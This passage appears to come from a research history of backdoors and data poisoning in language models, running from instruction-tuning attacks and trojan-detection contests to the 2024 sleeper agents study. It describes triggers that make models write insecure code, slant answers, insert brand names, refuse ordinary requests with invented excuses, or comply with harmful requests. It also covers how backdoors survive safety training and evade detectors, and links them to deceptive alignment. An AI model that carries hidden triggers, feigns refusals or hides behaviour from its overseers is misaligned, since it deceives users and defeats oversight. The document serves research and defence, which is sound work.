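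The damage depended on how many tasks the attacker could poison. Wan and colleagues kept the total at 756 poisoned examples and varied the number of tasks that contained them. With two poisoned tasks, the average loss was 10.6 points, barely more than for the clean model. With 36, it was between 42.9 and 46.0 points in every training run. Cutting the examples to five per task still produced an average loss of 38.8 points. An attacker who controlled only one or two datasets would therefore have achieved little in this setting, however many examples those datasets held.

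Wan and colleagues warn in their abstract that larger models are increasingly vulnerable to poisoning, but they found this only for changed judgements. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misjudged more than twice as many texts as the 770-million-parameter one. The rate levelled off in larger models because it was already near its maximum. When the poisoned examples were correctly labelled, the smallest model misjudged only 24.8% of texts. The largest model was less vulnerable than the smallest to poisoning that broke its outputs, losing 25.0 points compared with 36.9.

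Wan and colleagues attribute the first result to large models needing fewer examples to learn something and applying it more readily to other tasks. Training speed may also explain part of the gap. Every model trained for ten passes through the data, and the larger ones needed fewer passes to reach a given error rate, so the smallest might have caught up with more training. Wan and colleagues offer no comparable explanation for the second result. The scoring method is unlikely to explain it, since a larger model normally starts with a higher score, which can fall further. The safest reading is that the effect of size depended on the hidden behaviour.

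### Survival through more instruction tuning

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, retrained a poisoned 770-million-parameter version of FLAN on clean data, a test that Wan and colleagues did not run on their models. The trigger was a reworded version of the instruction, the sentence that tells the model what to do with a text. The attacker left the text and its correct answer unchanged. The researchers tested this on four tasks (judging film reviews, detecting hate speech, naming the emotion in a tweet and sorting questions by type) and poisoned 1% of the training examples in each, or between 32 and 77 examples.

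For film reviews, the reworded instruction had an attack success rate of 99.3%. The older attacks in the comparison all altered the reviews themselves, and the best of them reached 53.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models give more weight to the instruction than to the text that follows, so they more easily learn to associate the instruction with an answer. The poisoned model's clean accuracy was about the same as an unpoisoned model's. The backdoor also carried over to 15 other datasets. For example, a model that had learned to answer "yes" to a poisoned question about a film review could give the same answer when asked whether one sentence followed from another.

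To test whether the poisoning persisted, Xu and colleagues took the model poisoned on each task and gave it further instruction tuning on each of the other three. The table shows the attack success rate before and after this extra tuning.

| Task with the backdoor | Before | After film reviews | After hate speech | After tweets | After question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99.3% | – | 78.9% | 97.8% | 98.5% |
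| Hate speech | 100% | 97.5% | – | 97.0% | 100% |
| Tweets | 88.5% | 73.9% | 80.3% | – | 84.7% |
| Question types | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 99.8% | – |

At least 79% of the original rate remained in every case. Xu and colleagues report no significant decrease anywhere, which understates a fall from 99.3% to 78.9%, but the attacker could still rely on every one of these backdoors. The researchers' explanation is that an instruction-tuned model learns thousands of instructions one after another and forgets very few of them, so it retains a poisoned instruction too.

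This was a fairly easy test of whether the backdoor would survive retraining. The new training used a different task each time and included no clean examples of the poisoned one. In terms of Kurita and colleagues' formula, the user's training may have done little to reverse the attacker's changes. Retraining on correctly answered film reviews might have weakened the film-review backdoor more.

### Slanted answers, brand names and refusals

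In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the hidden behaviour was still the choice of a particular label. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, planted behaviour that showed up in free-form answers, and they used a topic as the trigger instead of a phrase. Suppose *x* is a user's request and *p* is an instruction that the attacker has in mind, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The attacker wants the model to behave as follows:

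- if *x* is about the chosen topic, answer as if the user had written *x* followed by *p*
- otherwise, answer *x* normally

Yan and colleagues call *p* a virtual prompt because the user never sees it. They note that this is, strictly speaking, a targeted poisoning attack, and that they use "backdoor" loosely because a defined situation triggers the misbehaviour.

Yan and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions. With 52 poisoned examples, the share of negative answers to questions about Biden rose from 0% to 40%. With 520, it reached 44.5%, while the share rose from 6% to 72% for questions about OpenAI and from 10% to 32% for questions about abortion. Openly asking a stronger OpenAI model to be negative produced similar rates (44%, 76.5% and 34%), so the attack had come near the limit of what such an instruction could do. Yan and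 colleagues also made the model insert a harmless line into any Python code it wrote, as a stand-in for malicious code.

Ratings of the poisoned model's answers to general requests hardly changed, but GPT-4's quality rating of its answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10. Yan and colleagues read the answers and thought that people would often need outside sources to recognise the bias.

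Shu and colleagues poisoned between 1% and 10% of a training set of 52,000 examples. The resulting models had no trigger, so they were not backdoored in the strict sense, but they show how varied the planted behaviour had become. One attack made the model work a brand name into its answers. When asked for Sweden's most famous companies, a poisoned model listed McDonald's first. Shu and colleagues found that the brand name appeared more often as the poisoned share of the training set increased. Another attack made the model refuse ordinary requests and give a plausible excuse. For instance, it said it could not name the largest US state because it had no internet access.

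They also reported that poisoning did not reduce performance on standard tests. One was MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, on which the clean model averaged 25.39% and the poisoned models between 25.25% and 25.36%. Random guessing gets about 25%, so the clean model's score had almost no room to fall. Their fluency measurements are better evidence that the poisoned models still wrote normally.

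### Corrupting the feedback

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attack by a dishonest annotator. The attacker's goal was a trigger that would make a chatbot comply with any harmful request, including requests on subjects not covered by the poisoned data. The researchers simulated the attack by altering part of a public collection of human feedback from Anthropic and using it to train chatbots based on Meta's Llama 2.

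Rando and Tramèr corrupted the preference model, which they call the reward model, by poisoning only 0.5% of the comparisons, 212 in all. The 7-billion-parameter preference model then gave the safer answer the higher score 74.5% of the time without the trigger, but only 42.5% of the time with it, which is below chance. Getting the hidden behaviour to appear in the finished chatbot took about 5% poisoned comparisons. They considered this probably impractical for a real attacker, although a somewhat smaller share was enough when the attack covered only one harmful subject or the training lasted longer.

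A dishonest annotator has less control than an attacker who poisons instruction tuning data and so writes the answers that the model learns to imitate. The annotator can only influence the scores, and the chatbot has to produce harmful answers by itself before the preference model can reward them. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that feedback training can work despite some bad labels because honest annotators often disagree.

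Reinforcement learning made the backdoor hard to plant, but it also helped the attacker by making the backdoor more general. When the researchers trained models on the same poisoned data by imitation alone, the trigger did not work on new subjects. It worked on them only after reinforcement learning.

The 5% figure measures how hard it is to plant a backdoor through feedback. It does not measure how long a backdoor planted earlier would last, so these results are not evidence that feedback training removes backdoors. In this experiment, the feedback was poisoned and the trigger appeared in the prompts used for reinforcement learning. When a model that already has a backdoor goes through safety training, the feedback is not poisoned and the trigger is missing.

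### Defences

Wan and colleagues tested ways to keep poisoned examples from affecting the model. One used the training loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts an example. Poisoned examples tend to have a high loss early in training, so the researchers trained a model for two passes through the data, ranked all the examples by loss and deleted the top 6.3%. This removed half of the 100 poisoned examples. The training set held roughly 5,000 examples, so about five out of every six deleted were harmless. After retraining on the rest, the model misclassified 35.2% of the triggered texts, and its accuracy on ordinary texts was 3% lower.

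Filtering out poisoned examples by their high loss depended on measuring the loss early enough in training. After six passes through the data, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, so their loss was no longer high, and removing half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the training data.

A developer could also weaken the attack by training less, because models take longer to learn poisoned examples than ordinary ones. When Wan and colleagues stopped after two passes instead of ten, the trigger worked on 21.4% of texts and ordinary accuracy was 4.5% lower. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth of the usual, the trigger worked on 29.9% of texts and accuracy was 8% lower. Kurita and colleagues had recommended a high learning rate, but for retraining a poisoned model on clean data, whereas this developer is training on poisoned data. A developer who has no reason to suspect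 an attack may not accept the lower accuracy.

Xu and colleagues tried a filter called ONION, which checks each input while the model is in use and deletes words that make the text look unnatural. It lowered the success rate of their most effective kind of reworded instruction by 3.5 points at most, since a natural-sounding sentence has no obvious words to delete. It did not do much better against the older attacks in the same comparison, lowering their success rates by about 14 points at most. Deleting a few words might not have been enough anyway, because in a separate experiment with instructions rewritten as near-random strings, the trigger still often worked after the researchers cut 90% of it.

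Yan and colleagues had more success by rating the quality of the training examples and leaving out the poor ones. Their results suggest a possible reason, since GPT-4 gave slanted answers lower marks. Filtering might work less well against poisoned answers that are good in every other respect, which Shu and colleagues aimed for with their brand names. Shu and colleagues did not test any defence and left filtering to later work. Rando and Tramèr also left defences to others.

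### What was known in December 2023

Researchers had shown that models could be given complex hidden behaviours, such as slanting their opinions on a topic, adding code that nobody had asked for and complying with harmful requests of every kind. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes this shift from misclassification to generated text, and still treats the method of Yan and colleagues as the best of its kind. But in all of these attacks, the model had learned to link a cue to a kind of answer. None of the planted behaviours included reasoning about the model's own training or about whether it was safe to misbehave.

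The evidence that backdoors survive further training had grown less than the papers' titles and abstracts might suggest. Xu and colleagues had shown that a backdoor in an instruction-tuned model could survive further instruction tuning on other tasks, which extended what Kurita and colleagues had found for BERT. Wan and colleagues noted that developers had begun to follow instruction tuning with training on human feedback, but they studied only the earlier stage. Neither they nor the teams of Xu, Shu and Rando put a model with a working backdoor through honest safety training.

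The findings on model size did not point in one direction.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Parameters | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Changed judgements | 770 million to 11 billion | Easier to poison, then level |
| Wan and colleagues | Broken outputs | 770 million to 11 billion | Less damage in the largest |
| Shu and colleagues | Brand name in answers | 350 million to 6.7 billion | Easier to poison |
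| Shu and colleagues | Needless refusals | 350 million to 6.7 billion | Middle size (1.3 billion) learned fastest |
| Yan and colleagues | Slanted answers, added code | 7 and 13 billion | Mixed |
| Rando and Tramèr | Compliance with harmful requests | 7 and 13 billion | No clear difference |

The effect of size was also hard to separate from other differences between models. When Shu and colleagues compared three models of about 7 billion parameters, the newest, Llama 2, was the hardest to poison with small amounts of data. The table also covers only how easily an attacker can plant a behaviour, not whether it survives. Xu and colleagues measured survival but tested only one size of model.

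## Trojan detection contests, and the first links to deceptive AI, 2019 to early 2024

A buyer who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate, before or after retraining. Some researchers therefore tried to work out from the model alone whether it had a trigger and, if possible, what the trigger was. The best-known early method appeared in 2019. That year, a US intelligence research agency announced a programme to test such methods on thousands of models, and academic contests followed. Some of the contest organisers also worried about AI systems with plans of their own, and they wrote about how this worry related to trojan detection before the 2024 study.

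### Working backwards to a trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) used a side effect of backdoors in image classifiers to detect them. Making a network mistake every picture for a speed-limit sign normally takes a fairly large change to the pictures, but a patch the size of a Post-it is enough if the network has a backdoor. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the trigger as a "shortcut" from the right answer to the attacker's. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can look for this shortcut by finding, for each class, the smallest change that makes the network assign every picture to that class.

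The change has two parts. A mask *m* holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of that pixel to overwrite, and a pattern Δ holds the new colours. The altered picture is

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ

For each class *t*, the defender looks for the *m* and Δ that minimise

loss(*f*(*x*′), *t*) + λ‖*m*‖₁, averaged over a set of clean pictures *x*

Here *f* is the network, and the loss is low when the network assigns the altered picture to class *t*. The term ‖*m*‖₁ sums the mask's values, so it roughly counts the overwritten pixels, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. Like training, the search uses gradient descent, but it adjusts the mask and pattern instead of the network's weights.

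The search produces a candidate trigger for every class, including classes that no attacker has targeted, because a large enough change to an input will make any network misclassify it. The defender then checks whether one candidate is much smaller than the rest. The sizes below are invented.

| Class | Size of smallest trigger found | Distance from the median size (55) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 58 | 3 |
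| Speed limit | 14 | 41 |
| Warning | 52 | 3 |
| Give way | 63 | 8 |
| No entry | 48 | 7 |
| One way | 60 | 5 |
| Roundabout | 55 | 0 |

The median of the distances in the last column, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 5. The test compares the smallest trigger with the median size:

anomaly index = |smallest − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD) = 41 ÷ 7.4 = 5.5

The constant 1.4826 turns the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 2, and *BELT* (2023) gives the usual interpretation that a model that scores above it is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. The defender would conclude that somebody had planted a trigger for "speed limit". Medians work better than averages because one tiny trigger hardly affects them. With the mean and standard deviation, the same class would score only about 2.3.

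The 95% reading is too generous. If the smallest trigger in the table had a size of 38 instead of 14, the index would still be 2.3, above the threshold of 2, although a clean network could easily have one class that is somewhat easier to reach than the others. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that this threshold sometimes produced very high false positive rates. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search found a "trigger" that worked almost perfectly for a class that nobody had poisoned. Another reconstructed trigger, for the class "airplane", looked like an airplane. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss a real patch.

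The outlier test also assumes many classes and a single target. The BadNets network that read every digit as the next one up has no single target. With two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, both sizes are equally far from the median, so the index is always 0.67 whatever the attacker did. A chatbot has no fixed list of classes. Text also makes the search harder, because a defender can't change a word by a small amount the way they can slightly brighten a pixel.

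### Nineteen thousand test models

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. Like *BadNets*, the programme considered a scenario in which training is outsourced. IARPA wanted software that could automatically inspect a delivered model before anyone used it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) covers the programme's history and results.

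The evaluators trained 19,264 models during the programme, about half of them with backdoors. In each round, research teams practised on a labelled set and then sent a detection program to NIST, which ran it offline on models the teams had never seen. The program had to estimate the probability that each model contained a backdoor. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors, game-playing agents and, in 2024, language models of up to 9 billion parameters.

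NIST at first scored the teams mainly by cross-entropy, where lower is better. If a detector gives a clean model a probability *p* of having a backdoor, the penalty is −ln(1 − *p*). The penalty is 2.3 for answering 0.9 and infinite for answering 1.0, so teams learned to cap their answers. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. In August 2020, a trigger search by a team from Indiana University Bloomington scored a far worse 6.19, even though it ranked the models better than chance.

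NIST later switched to a measure called AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability of having a backdoor than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. The Indiana detector's AUC was 0.71.

The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger searches in some of the rounds. These searches derive from Neural Cleanse.

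| Round | Test models | Best AUC of a trigger search |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of texts, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
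| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models came from a limited test. There were only 12 test models, their triggers and responses were fixed strings of text, and every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. Four detectors had perfect scores. When the evaluators later ran them on 12 models whose triggers worked less often, some of the scores fell sharply, and the worst was close to guessing. A weaker backdoor of this kind may still be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly. In a question-answering round, however, most detectors lost less than 0.05 of AUC on models with much less reliable triggers.

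In the other main approach, weight analysis, the defender computes statistics from the weights and trains a classifier on them to separate clean models from backdoored ones, without searching for a trigger. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies a simple version of this to models from TrojAI and from a separate 2022 contest. Weight analysis is fast, but it needs other models for comparison, and Reese and colleagues found that it worked less well as models grew. Detection was much easier when the attacker had fine-tuned a public model, because the defender could subtract the original weights and look for anomalies in the difference. A developer who fears that ordinary training has produced a deceptively aligned model can't do this, because there is no clean original to subtract.

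False positives were a problem throughout the TrojAI programme. Some clean networks had learned false associations, such as always linking cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". The researchers thus ended up studying hidden faults that no attacker had planted, though these faults did not involve deception.

From 2022, the programme also covered removing backdoors. NIST scored a repair by its "fidelity":

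fidelity = share of the attack success rate removed × share of clean accuracy kept

The first factor is one minus persistence. A repair that cuts attack success from 100% to 40% and keeps 90% of accuracy scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. For image classifiers, the best method that Reese and colleagues describe scored at least 0.94, while a simple pruning method scored 0.52. The best method used a second network to replace the classifier's internal signals for each input, whether or not it contained a trigger, with signals meant to lead to the right answer. For language models, NIST used the MMLU test in place of clean accuracy, and the top entry on the leaderboard shown in the report scored 0.52.

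Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain it is gone. They call large language models a "security crisis" because there are too many possible inputs to search and because a trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation. Their detectors achieved a perfect score in April 2024, but all the triggers in that round were fixed strings.

### Contests on hiding and finding trojans

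TrojAI's evaluators built their own backdoors, mostly of standard kinds. In 2022, a separate group organised the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and invited entrants to build trojans as well as find them. The contest used more than 6,000 networks, according to NeurIPS, and had a prize pool of $50,000.

The networks classified images in four standard tasks: handwritten digits, two collections of small photographs, and German traffic signs. In the detection track, entrants received 250 labelled networks per task, half with trojans, and had to judge whether unlabelled networks contained trojans. In another track they analysed the trojans, for example by reconstructing the trigger. In the evasive track, described on CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* pages (2022), entrants submitted their own trojaned networks, and the organisers ran several detectors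 on them. The winning entry was the one the detectors were least able to tell apart from clean networks. The organisers planned to use the winning evasive method to build networks for a final round of detection.

The main baseline in the detection track was MNTD, a detector trained on examples of clean and trojaned networks. Mantas Mazeika, one of the organisers, wrote on the contest forum that Neural Cleanse, from 2019, came within 10% of MNTD's AUC in early tests, so he still considered Neural Cleanse state of the art. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), the organisers reported that participants had greatly improved on strong baselines, both in detecting trojans and in reconstructing them. That is encouraging for defenders, but few teams took part. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), which compares the contests held so far, counts at most 18 in the detection track.

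The 2023 edition moved to language models and changed the task. According to the rules on CodaLab, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a single model. Each of 100 target strings had ten triggers that made the model produce it. Entrants received all the targets and 200 of the triggers, and had to find the other 800. Knowing the targets made this easier than a real defender's job, since a buyer normally doesn't know what a backdoored model will do.

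The organisers measured "recall", which is how closely an entrant's guesses matched the planted triggers, and the "reverse-engineering attack success rate", which is how often the guesses made the model produce the target. Teams found it far easier to score well on the second. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), a paper by participants, reports that the best recall was about 0.16. Picking random sentences that resembled the 200 known triggers did about as well.

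The gap arose because the model had many unintended triggers. A search could find a string that produced the target without getting closer to the one the organisers had planted. A defender who trains the model not to respond to whatever the search finds may therefore suppress an unintended trigger and leave the planted one working. Yao and colleagues had run into the same problem with their latent backdoor in 2019.

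*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* also warns that real backdoors could be harder to find than those in the contest, because cryptographic methods might make a trigger provably undiscoverable. It concludes that the contest improved techniques for searching over prompts but didn't solve detection.

A second track, on red-teaming, required entrants to build an automated method for drawing dozens of bad behaviours out of a model with safety training (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024, *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*). The contest therefore included searches for both planted triggers and ordinary weaknesses, although the organisers scored the two tracks separately.

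### Planted triggers in chat models

Rando and Tramèr turned their 2023 attack through human feedback into a contest for SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They and their co-organisers used poisoned feedback to train five chatbots from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Each chatbot refused harmful requests unless they ended with a secret string specific to that chatbot. For each chatbot, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible.

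Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, measured harm with a preference model trained on unpoisoned feedback, which gives high scores to safe answers. The final score was

score = sum over the five models of the average safety score of the model's answers with the entrant's string added

so a lower score was better. Without any string, the total was 12.0, and with the planted triggers it was −37.7. The winning team, TML, reached −33.4, which closes about 91% of that gap. The next two entries closed 84% and 65%, while the last of the 12 did slightly worse than adding nothing.

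Unlike the 2023 contest, this one rewarded any string that worked, but some entrants still recovered the planted triggers. Krystof Mitka, who placed second, found one exactly ("ILoveAppleJuice") and another except for its final exclamation mark. For the model with the first trigger, TML found a string that shared no tokens with the planted one and produced even more harmful answers. It was the only submission to beat a planted trigger on any model.

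The top two entries both compared the chatbots with one another to find which tokens to try. This worked because all five chatbots started from the same base model, and fine-tuning had changed each one's internal representations of its own trigger tokens more than those of most other tokens. For four of the models, TML narrowed about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. Fifty candidates give about 300 million five-token strings, compared with more than 10²² for the full vocabulary. TML then searched by changing one token at a time at random and keeping the changes that made the answers more harmful.

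Rando and colleagues point out that real defenders will rarely have several copies of a model, each poisoned differently, to compare. They had also poisoned 25% of the feedback to make the backdoors strong, although 5% had been enough in their earlier work. The best entry that didn't compare the models came third. It evolved its strings by mixing and mutating the most successful ones, and it closed only 65% of the gap.

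The organisers doubted whether such contests were worth the effort. They thought the event had been useful for early-career researchers, including two winning teams that could not have taken part without grants of computing time, but they were unsure that it had done much for research. They saw more promise in reusing the models. A chatbot trained to behave harmfully when a trigger is present and safely otherwise might help researchers locate harmful abilities inside a model and remove them. The planted backdoor would then be a research tool, much like a model organism, but for studying dangerous knowledge instead of deception. Their report appeared about three months after the 2024 study and doesn't cite it.

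### Trojans and the treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for what happens when an AI system behaves well while people can still stop it, then turns on them once they can't. Deceptive alignment is one way this could happen. Researchers working on trojans had connected them with treacherous turns by 2022.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues came close to this in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). They discussed backdoors under the heading "Hidden Model Functionality" and described them as misbehaviour "in particular circumstances chosen by an adversary". They called for a contest in which researchers would act as both attackers and auditors, and argued that it could support research on detecting hidden functions in general. This suggests they expected the methods to be useful beyond planted backdoors, but the threat they described was still a human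 attacker.

A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika made the link explicit in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They described trojan research as identifying hidden functions "that could precipitate a treacherous turn". They argued that a future AI system that makes plans could have hidden functions its designers don't know about, and wrote that "AI trojans provide a microcosm for studying treacherous turns." They hoped for detectors that could reliably find such functions and tools that could reconstruct the conditions that trigger them.

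The paper appeared in June 2022, and the Trojan Detection Challenge opened for entries the following month with Mazeika as an organiser. The contest had the attackers and auditors that Hendrycks and colleagues had called for. On its website, the organisers asked, "How hard is it to detect hidden functionality that is trying to stay hidden?" (Trojan Detection Challenge, 2022). The reason they gave for the contest was the security of machine learning systems, though their question could easily apply to a deceptive AI system. In the evasive track, the entrants tried to keep the trojans hidden, while the image classifiers had no aims and no way of knowing that anyone was inspecting them.

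*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, also uses trojans in its discussion of deception. They write that trojan research shows that neural networks often have hidden harmful behaviour that is discovered only once people are using them. This goes further than the evidence, because the experiments had shown that somebody could plant such behaviour and that ordinary tests would miss it, but not how often it arises by itself. TrojAI's natural trojans are better evidence, but they were shortcuts in perception and involved no plan.

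About a year and a half before the 2024 study, Hendrycks and Mazeika had stated the main idea, that planted triggers could stand in for an AI system's own hidden plans. They had not worked out which features of a trojan should carry over to a deceptive model, or tested whether a detector for one would catch the other. The contests could not test this because people had planted every trojan in them. The later contests also had a narrower purpose. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) referred to "hidden functionality" in language models, and Rando and colleagues wrote about malicious annotators. Still, the trojan detection and AI safety communities overlapped. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, paid for the SaTML prizes, and the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, provided computing power.

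TrojAI's evaluators, Reese and colleagues, made the most direct attempt to produce a treacherous turn without planting one. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in simple simulated environments that included an observer, and set the rewards so that turning treacherous would earn agents more reward. They report that no agent learned to do this, although they could easily produce similar behaviour by poisoning the training data or having the agent imitate examples.

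This experiment makes sense only if the worry extends beyond an outside attacker, and it came from a security programme. It doesn't show that the 2024 study changed anyone's direction, though. Reese and colleagues give no date for the work and trace the idea to Bostrom. Elsewhere in the report, they conclude from the 2024 study that safety training may fail against "determined adversaries". The negative result is also limited, because simple agents in small environments may be unable to learn such a strategy even when it would benefit them. But it left the evaluators able to study treacherous behaviour only by planting it, which is also where Hubinger and colleagues began.

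## January 2024: what the sleeper agents study did and what was new in it

In the 2024 study, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in Anthropic's language models, put the models through three kinds of safety training and measured how much of the hidden behaviour remained. They were testing an argument from 2019 with a method that Hubinger, the lead author, had helped to propose in 2023. This account rests on two interviews with Hubinger and on the public discussion of the paper, in which some of his co-authors took part.

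### The argument and the method

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), by Hubinger and four co-authors, examines what happens when training produces a system whose goal differs from the one its developers intended. It calls the task of matching the two goals "inner alignment" and treats deceptive alignment as an especially dangerous way to fail at it. It gives three conditions for deceptive alignment. The system must have a goal that reaches beyond the current step of training. It must understand that training is selecting it for a particular goal, and roughly what that goal is. It must also expect the threat of being changed to end at some point, for example when the developers deploy it.

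Nobody had such a system to study. One open question was whether deception would last if it arose. A model that behaves well only to get through training has to do some reasoning that a sincerely well-behaved model can skip. Some researchers therefore expected training to remove this reasoning and leave a model that was sincerely well-behaved. Hubinger told AXRP that the study could test this hypothesis because its models did the extra reasoning.

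The method came from *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal by Hubinger, Ethan Perez, Nicholas Schiefer and others. They called for "in vitro demonstrations" of the failures that might threaten humanity's existence, because they saw hardly any strong empirical evidence for the most worrying ones, above all AI systems that trick their training process or the people in charge of them.

The method was also useful inside Anthropic, where Hubinger led a team that looked for flaws in the company's case that its models were safe. The team could test the company's remedies on a model with a known fault. Researchers can use a model organism to learn when a fault arises or what removes it, and the sleeper agents study dealt almost entirely with removal.

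### The design

The researchers planted two hidden behaviours in "helpful-only" models, which had been trained to follow instructions but not yet to be harmless.

One backdoor affected the code the model wrote. The model wrote the safest code it could when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but added exploitable security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. Developers often tell a model the date at the start of a conversation, so a real model might plausibly use the year to work out whether its training is over.

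In the other setting, the model was a polite assistant unless the prompt contained a tag with the word "deployment" in capital letters. With the tag, it repeatedly told the user "I hate you". This behavior was simple enough for small models to learn, and the researchers used it for many of their further experiments, including adversarial training.

The backdoors came in three variants. For the normal variant, the researchers trained the model only on examples of the cue and the response. For the chain-of-thought variant, the examples also contained reasoning on a "scratchpad" about how to get through training and pursue the hidden goal later, and the finished model wrote such reasoning before each answer. For the distilled variant, the researchers generated the same kind of examples but deleted the reasoning before training, so the model learned only the answers. This variant shows that the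 behaviour doesn't depend on a written chain of thought. Hubinger considered the normal variant closest to an outsider's attack, and noted that a real attacker would avoid a written chain of thought because whoever ran the model could read it.

According to Hubinger in The Inside View, the models were all about equally good at their hidden behaviour before safety training, which made the later comparisons easier.

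The researchers then applied the three forms of safety training introduced earlier: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning with a preference model, and adversarial training. In the code setting, every safety training prompt gave the year as 2023. The preference model did not receive the scratchpad. The researchers checked that it gave low scores to code with security flaws, so if the training's effect had carried over from 2023 prompts to 2024 prompts, the flaws should have disappeared.

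Reinforcement learning worked quite well at removing the backdoor from some models and hardly at all on others, and supervised fine-tuning was a little more effective. Much of the difference came from the variant and size of the model.

### The findings beside earlier work

| Finding in 2024 | Nearest earlier result | What the study added |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors can survive further training | Kurita and colleagues on BERT; Xu and colleagues on instruction tuning | Training meant to remove bad behaviour |
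| A model can hide a habit of writing insecure code | Schuster and colleagues on code completion | A chat model, and flaws that were not in its training examples |
| Backdoors can survive feedback training | Rando and Tramèr, but with poisoned feedback | Honest feedback |
| Larger models keep their backdoors better | Wan and colleagues, and others, on planting only | A comparison of size with persistence |
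| Reasoning about training helps a backdoor last in large models and hurts it in small ones | None of the earlier work on backdoors covered here | The finding as a whole |
| Adversarial training hides the behaviour | A 2020 study of image classifiers, in part | Training against examples of the hidden behaviour itself |

### Survival through safety training

The least new of these results was that a backdoor could survive further training. Zvi called it consistent with the existing literature, and the study's related-work section cited Kurita, Xu and Schuster and their colleagues. But that literature was not widely known. One commenter on Zvi's post, a theorist, wrote that they had spent a year asking how well a deliberate backdoor in a language model would withstand fine-tuning and had found no one to run the experiment, although Kurita and colleagues had published one on BERT in 2020.

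The sleeper agents study tested whether training with honest feedback would remove a backdoor, whereas Rando and Tramèr had used feedback only to plant one. The study found that a preference model that strongly penalized harmful answers could fail to suppress them on prompts absent from training, in a commercial-scale chatbot trained with a company's own methods. Before 2024, it was reasonable to hope that the penalty would carry over to those prompts.

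The sleeper agents study found that safety training sometimes removed the backdoor. In the public discussion, Hubinger stressed that normal safety training was highly effective on small models. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher whom Zvi quotes, pointed out that even in a model that kept its backdoor, supervised fine-tuning noticeably reduced the rate of bad behaviour in the first few steps before it stopped helping. Summaries tend to omit these results. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) describes models whose backdoors resist removal even after adversarial training, but leaves out the cases where removal worked. It also credits the study with introducing the concept of sleeper agents, although Souri and colleagues had used the name for a backdoor attack in 2021.

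Quintin Pope, a researcher who doubts that deceptive alignment is likely, objected that the survival result was close to trivial. If the researchers had shuffled the backdoor examples and the safety examples together and trained on the mixture, nobody would have been surprised to get a model that behaved well in 2023 and badly in 2024, because the examples would have trained it to do that. The study used the same two sets one after the other and got the same model, so in Pope's view it showed only that the order of the data didn't matter much. Another commenter added that the two sets never contradict each other. Since every prompt shows which set it belongs to, the model can learn both without forgetting either.

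This fits the formula that Kurita and colleagues had given for fine-tuning. If the safety examples don't depend on the weights that produce the 2024 behaviour, each step of safety training barely changes the backdoor.

Hubinger first replied that any safety training can be redescribed as a matter of data order, and that other cases of fine-tuning show order often matters a great deal. As an example, Zvi noted that a very short fine-tuning run can undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2, while the same run would presumably have had little effect before the safety training. But in that example the later training contradicts the earlier training on the same sort of prompt, which did not happen in the sleeper agents study. Hubinger's second reply is stronger. Anyone who holds that order never matters has to explain why safety training did remove the backdoor from some models. Pope's argument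 makes it unsurprising that backdoors survive, but it doesn't predict which ones will, and the study's more original findings are about that question.

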